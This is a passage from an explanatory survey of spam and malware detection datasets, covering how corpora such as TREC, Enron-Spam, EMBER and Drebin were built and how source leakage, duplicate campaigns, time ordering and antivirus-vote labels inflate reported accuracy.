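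The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by NIST, compared spam filters from 2005 to 2007. For the first year, Cormack and Lynam merged Enron mail with spam from 2005, as they describe in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*. The 2006 evaluation had two public corpora, one mostly English and one Chinese, according to the University of Waterloo's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Public Corpora*. The 2007 corpus contains every message that one server received between 8 April and 6 July 2007, as Cormack and Lynam explain in *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*.

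| Corpus | Emails | Share of spam | Source of the spam | Source of the legitimate mail | Order in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (1999) | 4,601 | 39% | a postmaster and people who had saved spam | work and personal folders | lost |
| Ling-Spam (2000) | 2,827 | 17% | one researcher's inbox | linguists' mailing list | dates unreliable |
| SpamAssassin (2002–03) | 6,047 | 31% | ordinary addresses | forums, newsletters, willing correspondents | dates in the headers |
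| Enron-Spam (2006) | 33,716 | 51% | four collections | six Enron employees | kept within each class |
| TREC 2005 | 92,189 | 57% | public archive, 2005 | Enron, 2001–02 | kept, with the spam redated |
| TREC 2007 | 75,419 | 67% | one mail server | the same server | kept |

The sizes given here for Ling-Spam and Enron-Spam come from *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) and *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026). Copies of the datasets vary slightly, and the copy of Ling-Spam that Dalvi and colleagues attacked had 13 more spam messages.

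### Spam written for other filters

Fawcett describes how spammers had adapted by 2003. Early spam had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which mail programs could easily block. When filters began to search message bodies for words like "viagra", spammers broke up the words with punctuation or invisible HTML comments and padded their messages with ordinary English. These tricks were realistic in all four senses, since real spammers used them.

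However, those spammers were trying to get past the filters of their own day. They can't react to a filter that a researcher trains on their messages twenty years later. If the new filter depends heavily on one word, no spammer in the corpus will stop using it. A corpus records only one round of the game that Dalvi and colleagues simulated over many rounds.

Apache SpamAssassin asks the volunteers whose mail is used to set its rule scores to leave out spam older than two months (*Cleaning a Mail Corpus*). Older spam "uses different tricks and terminology", which makes the filter less accurate on new mail (*Corpus Policy*). Yet researchers still use the project's public corpus from 2002 and 2003 in papers published in 2026.

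How a corpus was collected also affects how skilful the spammers seem. One mailbox used at TREC left out the spam that Gmail had already caught, so some of the remaining messages had got past its filter. Archives built from spam traps, which are addresses advertised only to attract spam, also include messages that any filter would have stopped.

### Learning the source instead of the spam

In most of these corpora, the spam and the legitimate mail come from different sources, so a classifier can score well by recognising the source. This is called source leakage. In Enron-Spam, an Enron employee's name is good evidence that an email is legitimate, as "george" was in Spambase. Enron's own filter could have used these names in 2001, but they are useless to everyone else, and the test score doesn't show how much of the accuracy depends on them.

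Cormack and Lynam tried to prevent leakage in the TREC 2005 corpus. They rewrote the headers of about 50,000 spam messages so that Enron's server seemed to have received them between the summers of 2001 and 2002, and replaced the recipients' names and addresses with those of Enron employees. Then they ran two filters on the mixture and read through the words the filters had learned. They found and removed a handful of mistakes, such as incorrect daylight saving time and the wrong versions of server software.

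Spam datasets may still contain accidental clues to which emails are spam that their makers missed. In one example, Cormack's review *Email Spam Filtering* (2008) applies a filter to the "To:" lines of 18 emails, many of them with Enron addresses. The filter learned to treat "ENRON" in capitals as a sign of legitimate mail and "enron" in lower case as a sign of spam. Rewriting the addresses when preparing the dataset could have created this difference, but it could also be chance, given so few emails, or spammers' address lists may really have been in lower case.

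In *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications*, Hamid, Jha and Rahimi (2026) found leakage by inspecting their classifier's weights. They had merged six collections into 82,078 emails and measured the share of each email's words in each of 14 categories, such as urgency, authority and greed. Three categories had suspiciously large weights. One was technical discussion, which occurred almost only in legitimate mail, as one would expect when some of that mail comes from linguists and software developers. The researchers removed all three categories, but the other eleven may still contain weaker clues to an email's source.

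The problem is worse when the legitimate and malicious emails are also decades apart. *PhishSigma++* (2026) tests a detector on 14,571 legitimate emails, 78% of them from Enron, and an equal number of malicious ones, mostly from two phishing collections. The 1,860 malicious emails from SpamAssassin were harder to detect than the phishing emails. This may be because ordinary spam differs from phishing, or because SpamAssassin is the only one of the four sources to supply both legitimate and malicious emails, so recognising the source doesn't help the detector there. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

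*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news corpus, uses a simple check for this sort of fault, training a classifier on the metadata alone. For spam, one could train a classifier on only the year in the date line. If it scored well, a high score on that dataset would be weak evidence that a filter can recognize spam.

### Copies of one campaign

Spammers often send huge numbers of slightly different copies of the same message. Researchers usually divide a corpus at random, with perhaps 80% of the emails for training and 20% for testing, which puts copies from the same campaign in both sets. Even if the corpus has only three copies and one is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. The test then mostly measures whether the classifier can recognise a campaign it has already seen, whereas a deployed filter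 has to judge the first copies before anyone has labelled one.

Removing exact duplicates, as Hamid and colleagues did with 408 emails, leaves near-duplicates, such as copies that differ only in the name in the greeting. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* groups emails by their normalized text and keeps each group on one side of the split between training and test data.

Random splits also let a classifier train on mail sent later than the mail it is tested on. Fawcett counted words in one archive's spam for each week of 2002 and found sudden bursts. "Nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary", for example, all surged in week 18 during a wave of bank-transfer scams. In April 2003 spammers advertised packs of cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", and soon afterwards most words specific to that campaign had little predictive value. A filter in use when the campaign began had no earlier examples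 of it to train on, but a filter trained on a random sample of that spring's mail would have some. Researchers often ignore the order of messages when they test on the TREC corpora, even though the corpora's makers took care to preserve it. *AURA* (2026) merges all three with three other old collections and divides each by its proportion of spam, not by date. Malware researchers have the same problem, and some of them test in chronological order.

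### Missing signals and arbitrary spam rates

A deployed filter can check whether a sender or link is on a blocklist and whether other users have reported the message as spam. A corpus seldom preserves this information, and looking it up later can give the wrong answer. Apache SpamAssassin warns that an earlier user of its corpus might have reported its messages, including legitimate ones. In 2006 someone noticed that 41 legitimate emails in the corpus linked to a website that had since been added to a blocklist, probably because the domain had changed hands. Cormack points out in his review that reproducing such lookups properly could require a record of everything on the blocklist server at each moment.

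A filter trained on one of these corpora therefore relies mostly on a message's text. If an attack evades it, the further layers in a commercial filter might still catch the message for reasons unrelated to its wording.

The proportion of spam in a corpus depends mostly on how people happened to assemble it. Fawcett cites research datasets with anywhere from 16.6% to 88.2% spam. Real mailboxes vary too. In one user's mail, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. The three private mailboxes at TREC 2005 contained 11%, 11% and 82% spam. If a filter caught 99% of spam and wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate mail, about one in 440 blocked emails would be legitimate in the mailbox with 82% spam, compared with one in 13 in the smaller of the other two.

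Daily variation in spam can change which filter is best. If blocking a legitimate email is ten times as bad as letting a spam through, then missed spam should get 4% of the weight in the comparison on the day with the least spam and 47% on the day with the most. The better of two filters on the first day could easily be the worse one on the second.

### Testing on live mail, or in order

Fawcett proposed studying filters "in vivo", on a real account that receives mail over time and serves a real person. The spam rate, the topics and the consequences of errors would be realistic, and spammers could react. He suggested that researchers create new addresses, advertise them in a controlled way and keep what arrives. That produces a dated stream of spam, but no legitimate mail that anyone can share. Spammers also probably wouldn't notice one research filter, let alone adapt to it.

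The TREC evaluations were a compromise between a live test and a fixed corpus. The 2005 evaluation covered 53 filters and four sets of mail with 318,482 messages in total. Each filter received one message at a time, in chronological order, and returned a verdict and a score. It then received the correct label, as if the user had noticed and corrected every mistake immediately. There was no separate training set, so errors counted from the first message. Participants ran their own filters on the public corpus. To include private mail, the organisers had the owners of three mailboxes run the filters on their own mail and report only the results.

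Real users do not reliably label every message as soon as it arrives. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007) describes how the track added delayed feedback and active learning in its second year. In active learning, the filter selects which messages are labelled. In the 2007 track, one test gave feedback only on the first 10,000 messages, and another only on a single recipient's mail.

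Users' labels are also unreliable. The owner of the mailbox with 82% spam had reported a filter's mistakes as they came up, but Cormack and Lynam still found 421 spam messages labeled "legitimate". If they had not corrected these labels, a perfect filter would have seemed to block more than 4% of the legitimate mail.

Cormack and Lynam had expected the artificial public corpus to give very different results from the private mailboxes. Their preliminary analysis found that it differed from them no more than they differed from each other, and Cormack (2006), in *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, concluded that no filter had detected the forged headers. The detailed results are less reassuring. This table gives the percentage of spam that four of the best filters missed when their thresholds allowed them to block 0.1% of legitimate mail:

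| Filter | Public corpus | Mr. X | S. B. | T. M. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression model (Jožef Stefan Institute) | 1.8 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 10.3 |
| SpamAssassin, learning component only | 2.6 | 6.2 | 19.9 | 15.6 |
| SpamProbe | 2.8 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 12.0 |
| Bogofilter | 3.4 | 3.9 | 31.0 | 19.9 |

All four filters missed less spam on the public corpus than in any private mailbox, and the best of them missed less than a fifth as much. Some of the gap may be luck, since these filters are among the best partly because they did well on the public corpus. S. B.'s mailbox is small, and 0.1% of its legitimate mail is only six emails. But T. M.'s is larger than the public corpus, so size alone doesn't explain the gap. The results are consistent with some remaining leakage, and also with the public corpus having easier mail.

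In all of these tests, the filters learned as they processed messages, but the spammers didn't adapt because the organisers had fixed the sequence of messages in advance. In 2007, CEAS, a conference on email and spam, ran a challenge that instead used live mail, which the filters processed in parallel.

### A score of 99%

*AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threat Detection* (2025) reports accuracies between 99.9% and 100% for three phishing classifiers on 3,000 test samples. It says results this clean "should raise eyebrows" and suggests that artefacts in the data may have helped the classifiers.

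A score of 99% on a random split of one corpus shows that the chosen features can separate spam from legitimate mail in that corpus. This is worth knowing, because a filter that can't do even that is probably no good. But the score doesn't show which errors make up the remaining 1%. If half the emails are spam, the filter could be blocking anywhere from none to 2% of the legitimate mail, and most people would refuse to use a filter that blocked 2%. The score also doesn't measure how well the filter would handle a different company's mail, the next spam campaign or a spammer trying to evade this particular filter.

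High scores are also too common to distinguish good filters from bad ones. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025), every filter did well on SpamAssassin, Enron-Spam and TREC 2007 until the researchers changed the messages. Biggio and colleagues' eight filters also scored almost the same before the attack.

### Training on one corpus, testing on another

Testing a classifier on a source it has never seen shows how much it depends on the source. Hamid and colleagues trained their classifier on five of their collections, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for each collection. The ROC AUC was 0.74 on a random split of the merged data and ranged from 0.62 to 0.84 on unseen sources, which is better than chance but uneven. When the unseen source was Nazario's collection of phishing emails, the classifier missed about seven in ten at the default threshold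 (accuracy 0.29). The model was deliberately simple and used only categories of persuasive words, so one that uses the whole text might do better.

Language models seem to transfer better. *Improving Phishing Email Detection Performance of Small Large Language Models* (2025) trained small language models and older kinds of classifier on either SpamAssassin or a 2008 corpus from CEAS, then tested them on Enron and Ling-Spam mail. Two of the language models had accuracy above 0.85 on all four corpora and transferred better than the older classifiers. However, Enron-Spam contains spam taken from the SpamAssassin corpus, so anyone who trains on one and tests on the other has to remove the shared messages first to keep the test independent.

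Training a model on several corpora is different from testing it on a corpus it hasn't seen, although the results can look similar. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues, 2026) compares three language models trained on Enron-Spam alone with the same models trained on a mixture of Enron-Spam, SpamAssassin and a newer phishing corpus. With the mixture, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.60 to 0.91 for Google's Gemma 2 and fell from 0.78 to 0.66 for Meta's Llama 3.1. But the first score in each pair was measured on Enron mail and the second on the mixture, so the test changed along with the training. The mixed training data also included all three sources, so 0.91 doesn't show how Gemma would do on a fourth.

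Researchers also lose track of what the corpora contain as they merge them and pass them on. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) had to correct the labels in a large merged dataset because "positive" meant spam, not phishing, in all the original corpora. Hamid and colleagues' "phishing" class also includes the spam from Enron-Spam, Ling-Spam and SpamAssassin. *AURA* describes the TREC 2005 corpus as mail from a live server, but this is not true of its forged headers or of the mixture as a whole. Bobe and colleagues describe their newer corpus as exclusively phishing, but they report precision between 0.5 and 0.65 on it, which is possible only if it also contains legitimate mail.

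### Recent and AI-written messages

Spam classifiers trained on old data don't always fail on newer messages. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested a text-message classifier trained on data from 2012 to 2024 on Smishtank, a collection of fraudulent texts submitted by the public and published by researchers in 2024. Only 61 of the messages, or 6.7%, were unlike anything in the training data, and the paper concludes that the classifier could still detect spam. This is good evidence that the classifier didn't depend on one source of spam, but weaker evidence that it works on newer messages, because the training data also ran to 2024. Smishtank also contains no legitimate messages, so the test couldn't measure false alarms.

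Some researchers now have language models write the test emails. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) argues that the clumsy phishing in old corpora is less and less like what attackers send. Its 1,000 phishing emails combine links from real phishing campaigns with text written by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The legitimate emails are also artificial, and they follow strict rules against urgency and requests for verification or passwords. Real banks and employers often send emails that break these rules. Leaving out such emails makes the two classes easier to tell apart, so this corpus, like the old ones, misrepresents real email.

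Classifiers trained on older phishing emails may handle AI-written ones better than expected. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites a model that was trained only on conventional phishing and legitimate email but reached an F1 score of 91% on 333 AI-written phishing emails aimed at specific people.

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) contains 3,300 real emails and 19,800 variants written by a language model, six for each original. The dataset records which original each variant came from, so a researcher can keep an original and all its variants together in either the training set or the test set. Older corpora rarely make this possible for emails from the same campaign. Only the originals are evidence of what people actually send. The AI-written phishing is a simulated attack, and a spammer using the same language model might prompt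 it differently.

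## What malware datasets record

Malware researchers can easily download malicious files from sharing sites, but copyright often prevents them from publishing harmless programs. Programs are also harder to label than emails. Most people can recognise spam by reading it, but even a trained analyst can take a long time to work out what a program does.

Researchers tend to publish feature vectors instead of programs, and they base the labels on the results of antivirus scans. They usually get these results from VirusTotal, which runs each uploaded file through about 70 antivirus products. They label a file malicious if enough products flag it and harmless if none do. The malware in these datasets is real, but it is labelled correctly only if antivirus companies eventually recognised it.

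### The main collections

Drebin, from 2014, is one of the earliest and most widely used Android datasets, with more than 3,000 citations according to *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025). A detector, also called Drebin, records yes-or-no features of an app, such as whether it contains a particular web address, and adds up their weights as the toy spam filter does. Many later datasets are samples from AndroZoo, a growing archive of apps from Google Play and other markets. AndroZoo held about 8.5 million apps in early 2019 and has since passed 25.8 million.

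The standard dataset for Windows programs is *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), which contains features of 1.1 million files and each file's hash, a fingerprint that lets other researchers find the same file elsewhere. The training set has 300,000 each of malicious, harmless and unlabelled files. The test set has 100,000 each of malicious and harmless files from the last two months of 2017. A classifier with default settings reached a ROC AUC above 0.999, which left little room for improvement. The next version, EMBER2018, has a million files chosen to be harder for machine learning to classify. Elastic, the company that hosts both versions, warns researchers about this difference because someone comparing the two years could mistake it for a change in malware.

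*SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) released features for nearly 20 million Windows files from January 2017 to April 2019. Harang and Rudd considered EMBER too small to reliably measure false positive rates of 1 in 1,000 or below. They also published 9.9 million of the malicious files themselves, after setting two header fields in each to zero so that the files couldn't run. Researchers can edit these files, but can't measure what share of the edited files still work without first restoring those fields.

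EMBER2024 covers September 2023 to December 2024. It includes three kinds of Windows program as well as Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. Joyce and colleagues took the same number of files from each of 64 weeks, using the first 52 for training and the last 12 for testing.

This table compares the datasets with two Android datasets that Chow and colleagues examined, APIGraph and Transcendent:

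| Dataset | Platform | Files | Dates | Detections needed for a "malicious" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph | Android | 320,001 | 2012–18 | 15 |
| Transcendent | Android | 259,230 | 2014–18 | 4 |
| EMBER (2017) | Windows | 1.1 million | up to 2017 | 41 |
| SOREL-20M | Windows | nearly 20 million | 2017–19 | several sources combined |
| EMBER2024 | six file formats | 3.2 million | 2023–24 | 5 |

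### Labels by vote

EMBER's labelled data from 2017 leaves out files that only some antivirus products flag. Anderson and Roth labelled a file malicious if more than 40 products detected it and harmless if none did, so a file with 30 detections is excluded even though it is almost certainly malware. They acknowledge that this makes the dataset "relatively 'easy'", since nearly every product already recognises the malware in it. VTFeed, a later Windows dataset used in *RS-Del* (2023), similarly requires at least 40 detections for malware and none for harmless files.

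In AndroZoo, a threshold of four excludes more than 56% of the apps that at least one product flags. Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with different thresholds and tested a detector called HCC on each version. Over the last 18 months of data, its average F1 score was 0.84 with the original threshold of 15, 0.79 with a threshold of 4, and 0.68 with a threshold of 2. On Transcendent, changing the threshold made no statistically significant difference. Chow and colleagues recommend a threshold of 2 because it keeps more of the malware people encounter. But two products can both be wrong, so the lower score at that threshold may be partly due to bad labels.

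The discarded files matter most for research on evasion. Suppose a malware author alters a program until only three of 70 products flag it. Joyce and colleagues leave such a file out of EMBER2024 because it has too many flags to count as harmless but too few to count as malware. If no product ever flags the program, they label it harmless. A detector trained on that label learns that similar programs are safe, and a test counts the detector as correct when it lets the program through. Lowering the number of flags required for the malware label doesn't solve this problem.

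Labels become more accurate with time, because antivirus companies learn to detect some of the malware they first missed. Joyce and colleagues retrieved each file's results within 24 hours of its first upload and again at least 90 days later. They made sure that every apparently harmless file was rescanned at least 30 days after the upload. They also required the five detections to come from products with no known connection, since some companies license another company's scanning engine and their results aren't independent. *AndroTruth* (2025) takes its labels from experts' technical reports instead of counting antivirus detections, though experts probably don't choose which malware to write about at random.

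Removing near-duplicates also changes what a test measures. Joyce and colleagues gave each file a fingerprint that changes little when the file changes slightly, and discarded any file whose fingerprint was too close to that of a file already selected from the same week. If a criminal sends out 10,000 slightly different copies of a program in one week, perhaps only one ends up in the dataset. The detection rate is therefore closer to the share of distinct malicious programs caught than to the share of users' incoming malicious files that would be caught. Copies from different weeks can remain, so a test file may closely resemble a training file, which is reasonable because a deployed detector has also been trained on recent malware.

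### Learning the market or the packer

Source leakage affects malware datasets as well as spam corpora. The Adobe Malware Classifier, an early free tool, was trained on about 100,000 malicious and 16,000 harmless files, and most of the harmless ones were part of Windows. Critics suspected it had learned to distinguish Windows components from everything else. When Anderson and Roth ran it on EMBER, it wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless files. Anderson and Roth point out that its training data was also old, so leakage may not be the only cause.

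Chow and colleagues tested for leakage in Android apps more directly. They collected malicious and harmless apps from Google Play and from other markets, then trained detectors on different combinations. These are the F1 scores of the Drebin detector:

| Training data | Test data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Google Play | 0.78 |
| Google Play | other markets | 0.27 |
| malware from one source, harmless apps from the other | the same arrangement | 0.90 |
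| malware from one source, harmless apps from the other | the sources swapped | 0.08 |

The last two rows show that the detector relied heavily on clues to where an app came from. It did very well when the app's market suggested the correct label, and failed when it suggested the wrong one. The same happened with the other four detectors. Chow and colleagues credit *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) with having already shown that mixed sources can teach a detector such false associations. In APIGraph, almost all the harmless apps are from Google Play, while 82% of the malware is from VirusShare, a malware archive.

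Packing can mislead a detector in a similar way. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small piece of code that restores it when somebody runs it. Static features then describe mostly the packed shell rather than the program inside. Malware authors use packers to hide their code, but legitimate developers also use them, for example to make files smaller or harder to copy.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 malicious training files are packed, compared with 50 of 1,000 harmless ones. A detector that flags every packed file would catch 60% of the malware with a false positive rate of 5%, without learning anything about what malware does. It would also flag any company's harmless packed software and miss all unpacked malware. Packing is a confounder, a third factor that makes two things look more closely related than they are. Using equal numbers of malicious and harmless files doesn't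 remove it. Researchers would need to compare packed malware with packed harmless programs, preferably made with the same packer.

EMBER2024 only partly records which files are packed. It lists a packer for 99,235 malicious files, about 6% of the malware, but takes the names from antivirus detections. Packed malware is therefore untagged if its detections don't mention a packer, and packed harmless software is untagged because it has no detections. The parsing warnings in the dataset's feature vectors are useful clues, partly because packed malware often causes them, but a detector that relies on them may be responding to the packing.

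Packing also limits what we can learn from some simulated attacks. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) selected 5,000 unpacked programs for its attacks, because altering packed ones might have broken them. That choice makes technical sense, but the results don't show how the same attacks would work on packed malware.

### Training on the future

Malware researchers, like spam researchers, often mix files from all dates before splitting them into training and test sets. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues measured how much this inflates results in *TESSERACT* (2018). They used 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, dated January 2014 to December 2016, and about 10% of the apps were malicious. They stopped at 2016 because earlier research had found that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle.

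They tested Drebin and another published detector, MaMaDroid, in four ways. The F1 scores below are all for 10% malware in both training and testing:

| Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Dates mixed at random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

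Only the last row is possible in practice. Random mixing gives higher scores because malware comes in families of closely related programs, much as spam comes in campaigns. A detector trained on one member of a family can usually recognise the others, even if the whole family first appeared after the detector would have been deployed. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) notes that Arp and colleagues call the use of future data "temporal snooping". The fault in the third row is that the malware is older than the harmless apps, so a detector can learn to recognise old apps by the Android functions they lack.

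Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test. All training files must be older than all test files, malicious and harmless files must come from the same period, and the share of malware in the test set must be close to its share in real use. The third rule matters as much as the other two. With 90% malware in both training and testing, Drebin's F1 score on the 2015 and 2016 apps was 0.94 and MaMaDroid's was 0.96, so both detectors seemed to have survived two years of change. But a program that flags every app would have a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1 on this test, so its F1 score would be

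2 × 0.9 × 1 / (0.9 + 1) = 0.95.

Drebin did no better. When the test contained 10% malware instead, the MaMaDroid detector's score fell from 0.96 to 0.30. The researchers' estimates of the real share of malware among Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and they settled on 10%. That figure doesn't apply to other settings. They cite studies of desktop computers in which most program downloads were malicious.

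To compare detectors over a long period, Pendlebury and colleagues average their scores over time. If f(k) is a detector's score in month k and there are N months, the "area under time" is

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1.

A detector with monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 has an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. Over the two test years, the AUT was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep-learning detector that uses Drebin's features. Drebin did better than the deep-learning detector for the first few months, so the best choice depends on how often a company can retrain. MaMaDroid, the worst of the three, had the highest F1 score in the original publications, where it was tested on data with 86% malware. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that detectors may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

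### Dates and lucky years

Time-ordered testing needs reliable dates, which malware lacks. Attackers can change the date inside an Android app, and Android development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. The date of the first upload to VirusTotal shows only when somebody submitted the file. For apps published on Google Play between 2021 and 2023, Chow and colleagues found that VirusTotal's dates matched the publication dates little better than random later dates did. They recommend using the date an app appeared in its market.

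No equivalent exists for most Windows programs. Ponte and colleagues needed dates for 125,921 Windows files and found only a third of them on VirusTotal. Of the files they checked, 45% had a first upload date later than the date the dataset's maker collected them. They instead used the timestamps inside the files and removed the obviously false ones.

Old malware also comes back, and Chow and colleagues' industry contacts confirmed that they still see malware years after it first appeared. If a criminal republishes a 2015 app in 2018, its creation date still places it in 2015, even though people would encounter it in 2018. The researchers sampled apps with creation dates from 2014 to 2018 from the archive as it was in 2019 and as it was in 2025, and the two versions gave different mixes of malware families.

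Even with correct dates, results from one pair of training and test years can be misleading. On Transcendent, MalScan had the highest AUT of the five detectors, 0.83, when trained on apps from 2017 and tested on apps from 2018. For the three earlier pairs of years, its AUT was between 0.42 and 0.53, and Drebin scored higher each time. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and recommend reporting the average over several pairs of years and how much the scores vary.

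The researchers then applied all their recommendations to a new sample of 196,450 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, 10% of which were malware. The five detectors' average scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.46. When the researchers kept the same number of malicious apps but used far fewer harmless ones, raising the share of malware to 42%, the scores rose to between 0.55 and 0.61. The scores were lower in the first test mainly because it had a larger share of harmless apps, which is closer to what an app market contains. The researchers acknowledge that a lower score doesn't prove that a test is more realistic.

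Chow and colleagues also examined 42 Android datasets and found that 40 broke at least three of their five recommendations. Most of the datasets predate the recommendations, and some of the rules, such as the threshold of two detections, are debatable. But only seven datasets had been tested on different time splits, a precaution that is hard to argue against.

### Drift as a record of real attackers

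Newer tests mostly confirm that detectors get worse with age. In *Moirae* (2026), a detector trained on Android apps from 2011 to 2016 was 92.5% accurate on apps from 2017 but 61.5% accurate on apps from 2021. The paper's own system, which uses AI agents and needs no training on the dataset, stayed between about 87% and 92%. However, if the models behind the agents were trained on text written after 2021, that text may have described the malware in the test, which would be a new form of temporal snooping. *McNdroid* (2026) provides 858,859 Android apps already split by time, so that researchers can compare detectors using the same splits.

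Ponte and colleagues did the equivalent for Windows with 30 detectors trained on EMBER's files from 2017. The best one, which uses EMBER's features, had an F1 score of 0.99 on other files from the same dataset and 0.78 on files from 2019 to 2022. MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, also scored 0.99 on the 2017 files but only 0.52 on the later ones. Tests on the 2017 files alone would not have revealed this difference between the two detectors. But the later files came from a different collection, so the drop in scores reflects both the passage of time and the change of source.

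A detector can miss malware simply because it comes from a new source. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) generates attacks by altering real malware from two collections. Before any alteration, a detector trained on EMBER2018 caught only 42.1% of the malware in one collection and 73.4% in the other.

*REPLICANT* (2026) argues that malware authors keep adapting to avoid detection and to improve their programs, so concept drift is partly a result of evasion. Unlike a simulated attack, a time-ordered test therefore includes changes that real malware authors thought worth making.

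The datasets don't show which changes malware authors made to avoid detection. Malware also changes because Android adds new functions, developers switch to other programming tools, or criminals find a more profitable kind of fraud. Harmless programs change as well. As with old spam, malware authors were reacting to the security products in use at the time, not to the detector a researcher is testing now. A detector that holds up against drift could still be easy to evade for someone who targets it specifically.

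### False alarms among a million files

The share of malware affects more than comparisons between papers. It determines whether anyone can use a detector at all. Joyce and colleagues' detector catches 94.48% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose a company scans a million files, of which 1%, or 10,000, are malicious:

- The detector flags 0.9448 × 10,000 = 9,448 malicious files.
- It also flags 0.01 × 990,000 = 9,900 harmless files.

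The detector's precision is 49%, compared with 99% on the balanced test set, so more than half of its 19,348 alarms are false. This base-rate effect is easy to miss when a paper reports only the detection rate and the false positive rate.

Lowering the false positive rate usually helps more than catching a little more malware. Anderson and Roth's detector caught about 93% of the malware in EMBER's test set at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, the same million files would produce about 9,300 correct alarms and 990 false ones, a precision of 90%. The company would probably do worse, since EMBER's malware is easy to detect, but the example shows why antivirus companies care about such low false positive rates.

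Measuring low false positive rates takes a lot of harmless files. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would raise one false alarm on average across EMBER's 100,000 harmless test files, but it could easily raise none or three. On the 2.8 million harmless files in SOREL-20M's test set, it would raise about 28.

The detection threshold also affects how often simulated attacks succeed. If a company raises it to reduce false alarms, an attacker doesn't have to lower a file's score as far to get it through. An attack success rate measured at a false positive rate of 1% may therefore understate the success rate against a detector that has to run at 0.1%.

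### Malware that every scanner first missed

EMBER2024's challenge set comes closest to a record of successful evasion. It contains 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal missed at first. When each file was rescanned at least 30 days later, at least five unrelated products flagged it. Earlier datasets had no such collection.

Joyce and colleagues' detector had a ROC AUC of 0.9969 on the ordinary test and 0.9542 on the challenge test. The probability that it rated a random harmless file as more suspicious than a random malicious one therefore rose about fifteenfold, from 0.3% to 4.6%. ROC AUC doesn't depend on the share of malware in a test, so the two scores can be compared fairly.

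The precision-recall AUCs of 0.9971 and 0.5722 aren't directly comparable, because the first test had one harmless file for each malicious one, while the challenge test had about 48. A better comparison is with another of the researchers' tests, which used 2,709 malicious files from families that don't appear in the training data. The precision-recall AUC on that test was 0.8992, even though it had about 112 harmless files for each malicious one. The challenge files are therefore harder to detect than malware that is merely from an unfamiliar family.

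The changing ratio also distorts the comparison between file types. These are the results of detectors trained separately for each type:

| File type | Harmless files per challenge file | ROC AUC | Precision-recall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 32-bit | 56 | 0.969 | 0.665 |
| Windows, 64-bit | 74 | 0.950 | 0.465 |
| Windows, .NET | 37 | 0.987 | 0.854 |
| Android | 94 | 0.910 | 0.237 |
| Linux | 8 | 0.931 | 0.601 |
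| PDF | 7 | 0.907 | 0.784 |

Joyce and colleagues conclude from the last column that Android apps were especially hard to detect. But PDF documents had a slightly lower ROC AUC than Android apps, and a precision-recall AUC more than three times as high. Much of the precision-recall gap probably exists because the Android test had thirteen times as many harmless files per malicious file as the PDF test.

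The challenge set may also be easier than it should be. Its files come from all 64 weeks, most of which belong to the training period. A detector tested on a file from October 2023 has already been trained on malware that appeared up to eleven months later, which breaks the first of Pendlebury and colleagues' rules. Joyce and colleagues excluded near-duplicates of a challenge file from the training data only if they came from the same week as that file, so near-duplicates from later weeks may have remained.

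The evidence doesn't show that these 6,315 files are real evasion attacks on machine learning. The products on VirusTotal combine machine learning with hand-written rules and signatures, which match known files. A file can get past all of these products just because it is new and nobody has written a signature for it yet. Its author may have changed it to defeat signatures, or tested it against popular antivirus products before release, without knowing or caring whether they used machine learning. Some of the files may be harmless ones that several companies later flagged by mistake.

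The malware authors could not have been targeting Joyce and colleagues' detector, because it didn't exist yet. Its poor results show that files the commercial products missed tend to be hard for it to detect too. A hash, a feature vector and a label are not enough to establish whether a malware author deliberately evaded a classifier. That would require earlier versions of the program and some evidence of why the author changed it.

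## Laboratory attacks on malware detectors

Outsiders don't know what was changed in EMBER2024's challenge files, or why. In a laboratory attack, researchers know both, but they often know much less about whether the altered programs still work, because checking this takes far longer than querying a detector.

### How software alters a program

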